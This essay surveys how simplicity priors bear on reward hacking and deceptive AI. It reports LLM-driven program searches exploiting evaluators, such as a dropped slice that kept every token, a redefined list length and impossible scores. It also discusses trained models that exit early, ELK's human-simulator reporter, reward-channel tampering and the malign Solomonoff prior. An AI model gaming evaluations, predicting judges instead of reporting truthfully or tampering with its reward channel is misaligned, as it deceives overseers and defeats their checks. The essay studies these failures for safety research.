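Prophet used a model of human code changes to rank its candidate repairs. In newer program searches, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its open-source reimplementation OpenEvolve, a language model writes the candidates itself. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the loop they share. The system picks parent programs from a database, favouring high scores, and puts their code into a prompt with a description of the problem. The language model replies with an edit. The system applies it, the evaluator scores the new program, and the program goes into the database as a possible parent. The loop runs hundreds or thousands of times, usually on several separate populations ("islands") that occasionally exchange their best programs.

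A user of AlphaEvolve supplies the problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long.

### A prior learned from code

The random edits of genetic programming favour whatever small changes the programmer built in. A language model's edits follow a probability distribution that it learned from existing code. Any such distribution defines a description length. If q(e) is the probability that the model writes the edit e, given the prompt, then

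L(e) = −log2 q(e),

so q(e) is 2^(−L(e)), the same form as the simplicity prior. But this length is measured in a code that gives familiar text few bits.

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a standard routine takes 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The routine's description length under the model is then about 30 bits. An odd trick of five tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a description length of about 50 bits. The model would generate the routine about 700,000 times as often as the trick, although the routine is 40 times as long. Length still matters because every extra token lowers the probability, but a predictable token lowers it very little.

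Using a language model to propose programs could make some exploits easier to reach. A search that added random bits had trouble finding the toy machine's three-instruction loop, but a language model can write such a loop in one edit. The model's distribution over programs also depends on the prompt. An exploit that uses details of the evaluator is hard to guess without seeing the evaluator's code, but it may be quite predictable when that code is in the prompt.

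Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, show how strongly the starting point and the prompt affect what OpenEvolve finds. They wanted a formula that combined several of 17 available measurements. In five runs of 500 rounds each, starting from a formula with five of the measurements, no program used any of the three that make up their best formula. The documentation listed those three, but the editable code didn't mention them. After they rewrote the starting program so that the editable code named the three measurements, a run produced a formula that used one of them. When the search started from a different method, its best score after 500 rounds was 6.2 out of 100.

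OpenEvolve doesn't penalize length in these experiments. It records the length of each program's source code, but uses it to keep the collection varied. The system sorts programs into cells by length and by how much their code differs from the rest, and a new program replaces an old one only if it falls into the same cell and scores higher. A long program can therefore survive alongside a short one with a better score. Even without a length penalty, the formula shrank from five measurements to three in one of the five runs. One run isn't enough to tell whether the language model tends to propose short formulas or the shorter one scored better.

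### The dropped slice

Poudel and colleagues wanted a formula for saving memory. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token and uses them again when it writes the answer. For a long prompt, this store, called the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy scores the tokens and discards those with low scores.

Each candidate policy was a short Python program with one function to score the tokens and another to select which to keep. The evaluator applied each policy to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that require finding and using information in long texts. In the final comparison, each policy had to discard 88% of the tokens.

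In four of the runs, Poudel and colleagues varied the settings to make the search explore more widely. Two of these runs produced policies that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache and 70.6 for the best existing method in the comparison. The researchers were suspicious, so they checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that they kept all of them.

The cause was a missing five-character Python slice. The original function rearranged the tokens so that the k best came last, where k was the number it was allowed to keep, and then used the slice to return only those k. The language model had dropped the slice while editing, so the function returned the whole rearranged list. The evaluator never checked whether this list was longer than k. It measured only accuracy, which doesn't fall when a policy keeps every token.

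Poudel and colleagues put the slice back and ran the two policies again. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, a difference of 41 points that the exploit had hidden. The best policy from their main experiment scored 84.6. When a policy keeps every token, the scores it assigns to them have no effect, so the search can't select for better scoring functions. The same thing happened in the program-repair experiment where one program deleted the target files.

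In this unusually clear case, the exploit is shorter than the corresponding honest program because it is that program with a piece removed. At 8 bits a character, it is 40 bits shorter, so a simplicity prior would favour it by about a trillion to one. Removing the same slice works on all 13 tasks and on a prompt of any length. But this doesn't show that the search chose the exploit because it was short. OpenEvolve had no length penalty and would have kept the exploit for its higher score alone. With a penalty, the search might also have deleted the scoring function, which no longer did anything.

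The language model need not have been trying to exploit the evaluator in this case. Dropping a slice is an ordinary mistake that an ordinary test would have caught, but this evaluator rewarded it. GenProg's deletions came about in much the same way.

The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. By then Poudel and colleagues had placed markers in the starting program to show that only the scoring formula was open to editing. At round 1,073, the best program was legitimate. It used all three of the measurements they had hoped for and scored 90.7 with 83% of the tokens discarded, close to the 91.2 of their own best formula. At round 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The slice was missing again, this time from the selection function, which lay outside the markers and was supposed to be protected.

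The markers were only comments in the code. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't tell the language model about them, and the part of OpenEvolve that applies edits didn't check whether an edit fell inside them. So the first failure needed only an evaluator that didn't check its input, but the second also needed an unenforced boundary. The researchers had planned three such runs, but two stalled, so nobody knows how often a long run ends this way. Still, three separate runs ended up with the same missing slice, which suggests that the edit is easy to find.

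### A list with a new meaning of length

AlphaEvolve's users have encountered more elaborate exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to it for three months, and the mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers report that AlphaEvolve frequently achieved high scores without useful progress, a failure they call reward hacking. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

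The report includes no code, but the general idea is that a program can return an object that misreports its own properties. Many programming languages let a program define its own types of object and decide what standard operations on them return. An evaluator that checks the length of a returned list then gets whatever value the program has defined. This leaves the evaluator's code unchanged, so making the evaluation function read-only doesn't prevent the exploit, just as storing the program separately didn't protect the verdicts on the toy machine.

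The exploit is general, because one definition works for every test that relies on a list's length, but it may not be short. Dropping the slice made a program shorter, whereas defining a new type of list adds code. The exploit is probably longer than a legitimate three-line solution.

The mathematicians were working on open research problems, though, where an honest program that improves on the best known result may run to more than a thousand lines. An exploit that redefines a list would take only a few. For some targets there may be no honest program, because the result the user hopes for is mathematically impossible. The shortest program that reaches the target score is then an exploit, however long it is.

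Researchers mostly have to infer how much shorter these exploits are than solutions. Poudel and colleagues print the altered line, so readers can count the missing characters. Bäuerle and colleagues rely on a user's recollection, and Ishibashi and colleagues count exploits but don't measure their length. OpenEvolve already sorts its programs by source length, so a researcher could make the comparison directly by labelling the exploits in its archives.

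### Agents that can read the evaluator

Ishibashi and colleagues built a search called Vesper, in which a coding agent makes each edit. The agent can open files, run tests and correct its own errors before it submits a program, whereas OpenEvolve uses a single reply from the language model. The agent works in a folder that also contains the evaluation code.

The test problem was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. The sum can't exceed about 2.88, because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's. This means π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. For a given sum of squares, the plain sum is largest when all the radii are equal, so it is at most √(26/π). With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex as the agent and nobody screening the results, Vesper recorded scores above 10 billion.

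In other runs, a second agent reviewed each program for exploits. It flagged 16.6% of the programs in one set-up with GPT-5.2-codex and 7.8% in another, but none of those written by the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The evidence is thin because it comes from one problem with two runs per set-up. The reviewing agent also ran on GPT-5.1-codex-mini, so the counts depend on how accurately that model identifies exploits.

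Poudel and colleagues expect roughly the opposite. They advise using models that reason before they answer, which they think are more likely to stay within a boundary that the software doesn't enforce. They didn't test this. Both views may be right, because a stronger model could make fewer careless deletions and still find more ways to exploit an evaluator it has studied.

Whether the model can see the evaluation code probably matters as well. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve on the circle problem with the same model, GPT-5.2-codex, it produced about 1,500 programs per run, and the highest recorded score was a possible one, 2.541. The agents in Vesper produced impossible scores from fewer programs. Vesper and OpenEvolve differ in several ways, so access to the evaluation code may not fully explain the different results, and this comparison wouldn't reveal an exploit with a plausible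 score.

### How one score can take over the parent pool

An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a search that tests each program independently, because high-scoring programs become parents of later programs. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that if one exploit with an inflated score dominates the choice of parents, its method spreads through the population and the rest of the search becomes practically meaningless.

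With the reported settings, an exploit could spread quickly. Each of the five islands holds up to five programs. The system picks a parent from the top 20% by score 70% of the time, and from the remaining programs otherwise. On a full island, the top 20% is a single program. If that program is an exploit, it is the parent of about 70% of the next programs on the island. Its offspring inherit the exploit and its inflated score unless an edit breaks it. Once exploits fill the island, the parents picked the other 30% of the time are exploits too.

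The exploit can then spread to other islands. The five islands are arranged in a ring, and after every 50 new programs the system copies the top scorers to neighbouring islands. If it copies in both directions, an exploit can reach all five islands in two rounds. That takes about 100 programs, while the unscreened runs with GPT-5.2-codex averaged 452 and 742 programs.

Only the ranking of scores matters under this rule, so a score of 2.64 would have the same effect as 10 billion if it were the highest. The size of the score does matter under other rules, such as picking parents in proportion to their scores. If an island held four legitimate programs with scores of about 2.6 and one exploit with a score of 10 billion, that rule would pick a legitimate parent about once in a billion times.

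The takeover is only a prediction, and the results of Ishibashi and colleagues don't show that it happened. If exploits had ruined the unscreened runs, we would expect the best valid program from those runs to be clearly worse. With GPT-5.2-codex, the best valid score was 2.63599 in both unscreened set-ups, and 2.63599 and 2.63110 in the screened ones. Ishibashi and colleagues state that screening helped the stronger model, but these figures don't support that. The exploits may have appeared late, or the 30% of choices from lower ranks may have kept some lines of descent free of exploits.

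An exploit can spoil the outcome without taking over the pool, because the search normally returns its highest-scoring program. In the long search that Poudel and colleagues ran, the exploit arose on a different island from the honest program and replaced it as the overall best. They recovered the honest result only by going back to round 1,073.

### When the score rewards something easier than the task

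A search that uses a language model can also find real improvements. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an existing design and scored candidates on a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks. The resulting probe had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the existing design.

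The biggest change was on very long prompts, where the share of missed attacks fell from 88% to 5%. But on a collection of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), that share rose from 2% to 11%. The new probe is better by the overall measure, and these figures give no sign of an exploit. They do show that a single score can improve while something the designer cares about gets worse.

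A combined score led to exploits in the experiments that Li, Woo and colleagues report in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026). They used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a language model to make it more likely to write whatever earned a high reward. This training changes the prior itself, whereas an evolutionary search changes only the programs in the model's prompt.

Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems. A program earned one reward for passing all the tests and another for finishing within 3 milliseconds. The researchers had checked that no correct program was that fast, so no program could earn both rewards. They tried three training methods that treated the two rewards equally. The table gives results on 185 problems held out of training. "Solved" is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts passed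 every test, and "quick exit" is the share of programs that ended within 3 milliseconds.

| Rewarded in training | 1.7B: solved | 1.7B: quick exit | 4B: solved | 4B: quick exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (before training) | 17.6% | 64.1% | 45.9% | 29.7% |
| Correctness | 32.5% | 31.8% | 59.3% | 25.5% |
| Correctness and quick exit | 0–1.6% | 96.6–98.4% | 7.5–12.3% | 88.6–93.0% |
| Quick exit only if correct | 33.5% | 31.0% | 58.5% | 27.7% |

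The models that earned both rewards learned to write programs that exit at once and solve nothing. The smaller model already did this in 64% of cases before training, so training could strengthen an existing behaviour. With a looser limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could meet, the smaller model still solved only 10% to 15% of the problems and the larger one 35% to 39%.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to reliability. Suppose training averages the two rewards, so each is worth 0.5. A program that exits at once always earns 0.5. If the model's honest attempts at a problem succeed 30% of the time, they earn 0.15 on average. They prove for a simplified model that, if honest attempts sometimes fail, the standard training method always ends up with the easier behaviour, even when it starts with a strong preference for the harder one.

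A search that stores whole programs behaves differently, because once it finds a correct program, that program scores 0.5 every time. The correct program would tie with the one that exits immediately, and a length penalty would break the tie in favour of the one that exits, since hardly any program is shorter.

This experiment put pressure on running time, not length. Li and colleagues come closer to a length penalty in an experiment with mathematics problems, where a response received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 200 tokens. Under most of the training methods they compared, responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a bare guess. The larger model solved 22% of the problems after training on the plain average of the two rewards, compared with 63% when only correctness counted. The parallel to program search is still loose, because the length reward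 applied to a written answer and had a fixed threshold.

Giving the second reward a small weight did not reliably help. The standard training method compares each response with a group of responses to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that none of the n responses is correct, and that K of them are short and earn a small reward w. After the adjustment, each short response gets

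√((n − K) / K),

and w has dropped out. With two short responses in a group of eight, each gets about 1.7, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. So on problems that the model can't yet solve, the training pushes towards short answers with full force. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the larger model's responses still shrank to nine tokens.

When a search ranks its candidates using a description-length penalty, the penalty alone decides the ranking for as long as every candidate fails every test, however small its weight. During that time, the search moves towards the shortest program it can generate.

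## Can the evaluator be simpler to learn than the task?

Most of the exploits described so far interfered with the scoring, by overwriting verdicts, deleting files or redefining the length of a list. A program can also get full marks without interfering, by learning how the evaluator decides and giving the answers it will accept. This matters most when people label the training data, because people make mistakes. A program that predicts the labels can match all of them and so outscore a program that computes the truth, which misses every wrong label.

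### What ten wrong labels cost

In a hypothetical task, a human judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 of them wrong. Under the two-part objective, a program that computes the true answers also needs a list of the 10 questions on which it disagrees with the judge. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 questions from 1,000, so identifying them takes about 78 bits. Stating how many there are takes another 10. The list doesn't need to include the judge's answers, because each is the opposite of the program's. It therefore adds about 88 bits to the truthful program's total.

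A program that predicts the judge needs no list, because it could consist of the true rule plus a description of when the judge goes wrong, such as "says yes to anything longer than a page". If that description takes 30 bits, the program's total is 58 bits below the truthful program's. If it takes 300 bits, the truthful program wins with 1,000 labels, but the program that predicts the judge wins once there are enough labels from the same judge. The table assumes that the judge always gets 1% of the labels wrong.

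| Labels | Wrong labels | Bits to list them | Bits to describe the judge's mistakes | Lower total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 88 | 300 | Truthful program |
| 10,000 | 100 | 817 | 300 | Program that predicts the judge |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8,090 | 300 | Program that predicts the judge |

The two programs are tied at about 3,600 labels. Extra tests helped protect against lookup tables, but here they put the intended solution at a disadvantage.

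The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. If they are random slips, they have no short description, so a program that models the judge has to list them individually, just as a program that computes the truth does. The truthful program is then shorter because it contains nothing else about the judge. The misprint in the earlier example with the rule 3x + 7 was a random slip. If a judge makes both kinds of mistake, only the predictable ones favour the program that models the judge.

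### Intended and instrumental policies

Paul Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the same problem for systems that answer questions. A developer trains an AI system to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. The developer trains the answers only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hopes that the system will go on to answer harder questions honestly. For example, if the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should say so when asked.

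Christiano uses the name "intended policy" for the hoped-for behaviour, in which the system reports in ordinary language what its own model of the world contains. The alternative, the "instrumental policy", answers well only because good answers score well in training. One such policy predicts what a human would say. The intended and instrumental policies give the same answers to questions that humans get right, but they can differ on any question where a human would be mistaken or deceived.

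He gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, the training data may contain predictable errors, as in the example with 1,000 labels. Second, a system that already predicts people as part of its job can reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas answering honestly may require new machinery to translate the system's model into language.

A reader's comment on Christiano's essay points out another reason an honest system may need more bits. A question usually has many correct answers that differ only in wording, and a system that has to match the human's answer must also predict its wording. If each answer could take any of 16 equally likely forms, the wording adds 4 bits per answer, or 4,000 bits for 1,000 answers, far more than the 88 bits for the mistakes. A model of how the judge thinks could save some of those bits, even if the judge never makes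 a mistake. Christiano suggests replacing the reward for imitation with a penalty that applies only when an answer is unambiguously worse than another, though he thinks this still has many problems.

### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the contrast with a story about an AI system that controls the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People then choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. But some actions make the video look good by tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. A predictor that foresees the video correctly must represent the tampering in its calculations. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions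 such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

To make the problem precise, Christiano and his co-authors assume that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a human has a single variable for where the diamond is.

The desired reporter, called the direct translator, computes each human variable from the matching variables in the predictor's network. To find the diamond, it checks the points in space and reports "in the vault" or "out of the country". The feared reporter, called the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video from the predictor to infer what a human would conclude. When a thief has tampered with the camera so well that nobody could tell, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

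The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know what happened. If the labels are all correct, both reporters get a perfect score and only the prior can favour one over the other. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, the simulator scores better.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how many label errors a favourable prior could tolerate, and consider a target of no errors in a billion labels. The two-part objective gives a rough estimate. With a few dozen errors in a billion labels, specifying which labels are wrong takes about 26 bits per error. If the translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, the objective still prefers it with up to about 37 errors that the simulator would have predicted. This is less strict than a target of zero, but it allows only one such error per 27 million labels.

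*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states part of this as theorems. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an agent robustly capable if it gets the best possible training score however conditions change, and an evaluation simulator if it always gives the answer the evaluator believes. According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This is because the score rewards agreement with the evaluator, so an agent loses points if it tells the truth where the evaluator is wrong.

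Friedl and colleagues' other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Then a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Their example is a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels ordinary code perfectly but would miss subtle, deliberately hidden faults. Nothing in training shows whether the system has learned to detect faults or to predict the engineer's labels.

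Neither theorem accounts for program length, and a search with a description-length penalty can violate the assumptions of both. The theorem about mistakes applies to agents with the best possible score, but the two-part objective favours a lower-scoring program if correcting the errors takes fewer bits than modelling the judge. The theorem about perfect labels requires indifference between programs, but a simplicity prior favours the honest program if it is shorter.

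### Which one is shorter?

At first sight, the translator should be shorter than the simulator, which is why Christiano and colleagues propose a complexity penalty. The simulator has to contain a complete model of how a human reasons, including how every concept relates to the others, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. Restricting the reporter to a single question should widen the gap, because the translator then needs only the few concepts in that question, while the simulator may still need the whole human model.

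A larger predictor may provide a counterexample. The simulator's length depends on the human's network, which stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator's length depends on how much the predictor's network differs from the human's. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translation may be short. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the translator has to define a person in those terms, and each further layer can add to the definition. The translator may eventually become longer than the simulator, and the penalty then selects the simulator.

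An appendix works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a few kinds of object. One kind has size 5 and moves diagonally, while another has size 13 and moves in a straight line. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, while the simulator has to store the humans' rules about how objects behave and where they come from.

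A pattern that fits in a 3-by-3 square of cells takes at most 9 bits. If the patterns were irregular and filled 100-by-100 squares, each would take about 10,000 bits, and five kinds of object would take about 50,000. The human's rules would barely get longer, because only the sizes recorded in them would change. So the simulator can be shorter than the human's rules, but whether it is depends on how large and irregular the patterns are.

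The assumption that the human model stays the same size may be wrong. The people who label the data could have AI assistants, which would improve as the predictor improves. The simulator would then have to predict what an assisted person would conclude, so it would grow too. However, if the assistants run on the predictor itself, the simulator can also use the predictor and hardly needs to grow. There may also be a limit to the complexity of what people can work out, even with help. The assistants' extra work is more likely to increase the simulator's running time than its length, which is one reason for interest in speed penalties.

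The simulator can be much shorter if the predictor already contains a model of people. In Tierra, parasites saved space by running their neighbours' copying code, and a reporter could likewise use the predictor's human model instead of storing its own. If, for illustration, a human model took 50,000 bits to write out but only 500 bits to locate inside the predictor, a 5,000-bit translator would be shorter than a simulator that stores the model but ten times as long as one that reuses the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues still concentrate on simulators that contain their own model, because preventing a reporter from reusing the predictor's model would not rule them out.

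A simulator that is much simpler and faster than the translator can also get around penalties that do not measure length. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later discussion of proposals for the same problem, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. A simulator could satisfy this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a human would consider possible given the video. Even with this addition, it would remain simpler and faster than the translator.

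These arguments don't establish which reporter is shorter in practice. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in every conceivable case, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a complexity penalty. They concede that their example with layers of physics isn't very realistic and couldn't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. They also think translation is plausibly already complex for existing neural networks, but they don't estimate its length in bits.

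### Goals and mistakes

A program that tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does has a similar problem, because it has to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a simplicity prior alone cannot identify the mistakes.

They describe a person with three objects. The policy π specifies what the person does in every situation. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors of reasoning. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if

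p(R) = π.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the program already knows π perfectly, so no further observation can help. They then construct three explanations that nobody would accept:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero for every action, and the planner ignores the reward and produces π anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
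- The person is perfectly irrational. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof that these degenerate explanations are among the simplest starts with the shortest pair of planner and reward function that explains the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π, and a short routine then turns π into any of the three explanations. Each explanation is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, where c is the number of bits these conversions take in the chosen language. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language reasonable if c is small.

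They also prove that a person's goals and the exact opposite of those goals give explanations of nearly equal length. For any planner p, they define a negated planner −p, which treats each reward function as if its signs were reversed. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the two minus signs change the length by at most c bits. A bad chess player, for example, may be trying to win and choosing poor moves. The same games fit a player who is trying to lose and is equally bad at that.

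These theorems treat a difference of up to c bits as negligible, but such a difference can matter under a simplicity prior. If the minus signs add 20 bits, the prior favours the original explanation over its opposite by about a million to one. A search that returned the shortest explanation could therefore get the sign right. But because the difference is so small, the result would depend on the choice of language, which has nothing to do with the person.

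### Is the true explanation longer?

The theorems prove that the degenerate explanations are near the minimum length, but not that the true explanation is much longer. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

One argument is that a realistic planner has to specify a great deal about human bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people were willing to pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and individuals, and people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So choosing one account of someone's errors seems to require information that their behaviour doesn't contain. People have also studied rationality for thousands of years without finding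 a simple method for separating goals from errors.

One objection is that Occam's razor may be sufficient. A person's behaviour π presumably comes from their goals and way of reasoning, so the shortest program for it may be one that applies a planner p to a reward function R. The three degenerate explanations all contain π. If the shortest way to write π is p(R), then each of them is the true explanation with a conversion routine added, and a search in order of length would find the true explanation first. This is consistent with the theorems, which prove only that the degenerate explanations are at most c bits above the minimum.

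Armstrong answers that the true explanation determines both the behaviour and how far each action falls short of the best one. This shortfall varies between situations, whereas in the degenerate explanations it is the same everywhere. A program that determines both the behaviour and the shortfalls should be longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to calculate the shortfalls from the behaviour. Nobody has found one, and Armstrong takes this as evidence that none exists.

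The failure to find a practical method is weak evidence about description length, because a method can take few bits to write and still be far too slow to use. One example is to try every program of a given length until one reproduces the behaviour, then read off the goals and the planner. If the objection is correct, this method would recover the shortfalls, although no computer could finish the search. The conjecture therefore remains open.

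Even if the conjecture is false, labelling some of a person's behaviour as error doesn't help a program that only has to reproduce that behaviour. The explanation in which the person wants nothing is close to a human simulator. It reproduces everything the person does, including mistakes, but cannot represent them as mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that it cannot get these from observation alone.

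### The reward-channel hypothesis

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out what the rewards depend on. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that such an agent may consider the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the reward channel delivers. The channel is whatever carries the reward to the agent, such as a number in a computer's memory. The designer wants the agent to learn instead that the reward depends on whether it has done the task. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards while the channel works properly. They differ only if something alters what the channel delivers, and an agent that believed the channel hypothesis would have a reason to alter it.

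The argument assumes that the channel hypothesis is not much longer than the intended one. If it is 10 bits longer, it may still have enough weight to affect the agent's plans, but at 100 bits longer, the agent has little reason to consider it.

Faults in the channel favour the channel hypothesis, just as wrong labels do. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and the channel has misreported 10 of the first 1,000 in a predictable way. The intended hypothesis then needs about 88 extra bits to encode the exceptions. A channel hypothesis that was 60 bits longer before those bits were added, including its description of the fault, would now be about 28 bits shorter.

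Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result that requires no assumption about length. When two goals recommend the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that could produce any agent that does well in training could produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but does not give its probability.

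With a simplicity prior, the outcome depends on how the agent's model describes the task and the channel. On the toy machine, an agent could identify a single verdict cell with a 16-bit address, while the intended solution took 120 bits. A real channel may include cameras, software and a person who presses a button, and describing all of these could take far longer than describing "the diamond is in the room". But the agent may need much of that description anyway to predict what it will observe. The channel hypothesis would then only have to point to it. Any claim that the channel hypothesis is short enough to matter is therefore a guess, and the answer may differ from one agent to another.

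## Can the simplest predictor be one that manipulates its user?

The human simulator and the channel hypothesis predict the data well for the wrong reason. Solomonoff's prior, which weights every program of length L by 2^(−L) and combines their predictions, includes stranger programs of this kind. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that some short programs describe whole worlds, whose inhabitants might predict the data correctly in order to distort a later prediction that somebody relies on. He therefore called the prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) fills in the steps and answers objections. The argument concerns an ideal that no computer can calculate, and it rests on estimates rather than experiments.

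### From short programs to distorted predictions

Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. Many programs reproduce the typing so far. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the universe from its beginning and reads off what the person types. This second program may be shorter, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the room is in now. The prior doesn't penalize its enormous running time. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

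The argument starts from the claim that a short program can describe a universe. Xu's example is the Game of Life, which takes between 6 and 96 bytes to program, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to between 10 and 1,000. The starting pattern is a guess, since nobody knows whether 64 cells can lead to intelligent life.

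Some of these universes would contain agents, meaning beings that act on goals. The program doesn't have to describe the agents, because evolution can produce them from simple laws if the simulation runs long enough.

Agents who discover that their universe has simple laws can infer that short programs simulate it. Events at certain places in their universe therefore affect the predictions of anyone, in any universe, who uses the prior. If the agents care about what happens in other universes, they have a motive to control those places. They would look for someone about to use the prior to make an important decision, then write out that person's data followed by whatever continuation suits them. As long as their output matches the data, the program that contains them keeps its weight.

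Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for a while and then switch without needing extra bits to specify the switch, because the agents decide on it themselves. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that never switches.

The last step in the argument is that such a program may be shorter than an honest one, even though it goes through another universe. Xu illustrates this with an invented language, python^10, in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times. Its "exec" command runs quoted text as ordinary Python and takes 44 characters, including brackets and quotation marks. A program of 100 letters therefore takes 1,000 characters directly but 144 through "exec". Even the line that prints "Hello, world!" is one character shorter that way. The shortest program for nearly any task in python^10 therefore goes through ordinary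 Python, and loses any safety feature that only python^10 has.

### Counting the bits

An honest program has to specify the laws and starting state of our universe, which take U bits, and the location of the data stream, such as a particular camera, which takes C bits. A manipulating program has to specify its own universe (V bits) and a rule for reading the agents' output (R bits). It doesn't specify the camera, because the agents work out which data streams matter. But they share their weight among all the streams they imitate, and Christiano puts the cost of this at log2 of the number of predictions they want to influence. If that cost is S bits, the manipulating program has the greater weight when

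V + R + S < U + C.

The figures in this table are invented for a case where the two universes are equally simple and the agents imitate about a trillion streams, which makes S about 40 bits.

| Part of the description | Honest program | Manipulating program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws and starting state | 300 | 300 |
| Finding the camera | 150 | – |
| Reading the agents' output | – | 30 |
| Sharing weight among streams | – | 40 |
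| Total | 450 | 370 |

The prior would favour the manipulating program by 2^80 to one. Like the general exploit's loop on the toy machine, the agents save bits by reaching their targets without a stored address for each. The saving shrinks as the agents imitate more streams, and in this example it disappears above 2^120 streams.

The agents' advantage comes from ignoring streams that nobody uses for anything important. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, and that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior whose language makes the agents' own universe short to describe. By these estimates, concentrating on those cases gives the agents an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

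Xu also compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe of agents with the data about the user's situation, which would take up at least a megabyte. This comparison is too favourable to the agents. A megabyte of raw data can have a short description, and the honest program generates all of it from the laws, the starting state and the location of the camera. The manipulating program has to be shorter than that description.

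A program without agents might make the same saving. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique of Christiano's post, points out that a program could apply the agents' filter directly, by sampling data streams from the prior and keeping those that inform important decisions. It would find the camera as cheaply as the agents do, and nobody inside it would distort the prediction. In the discussion below the critique, its writer estimates 30 bits for this program. The estimate for the agents is 96 bits:

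- 18 for a world in which agents arise
- 18 for an output that hasn't started before they arise
- 40 for guessing correctly how to control the output
- 15 for deciding to imitate important streams
- 5 for deciding to distort a prediction

On these figures, the direct program outweighs the agents by 2^66 to one. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the writer gives a range of 18 to 100 bits for the direct program alone.

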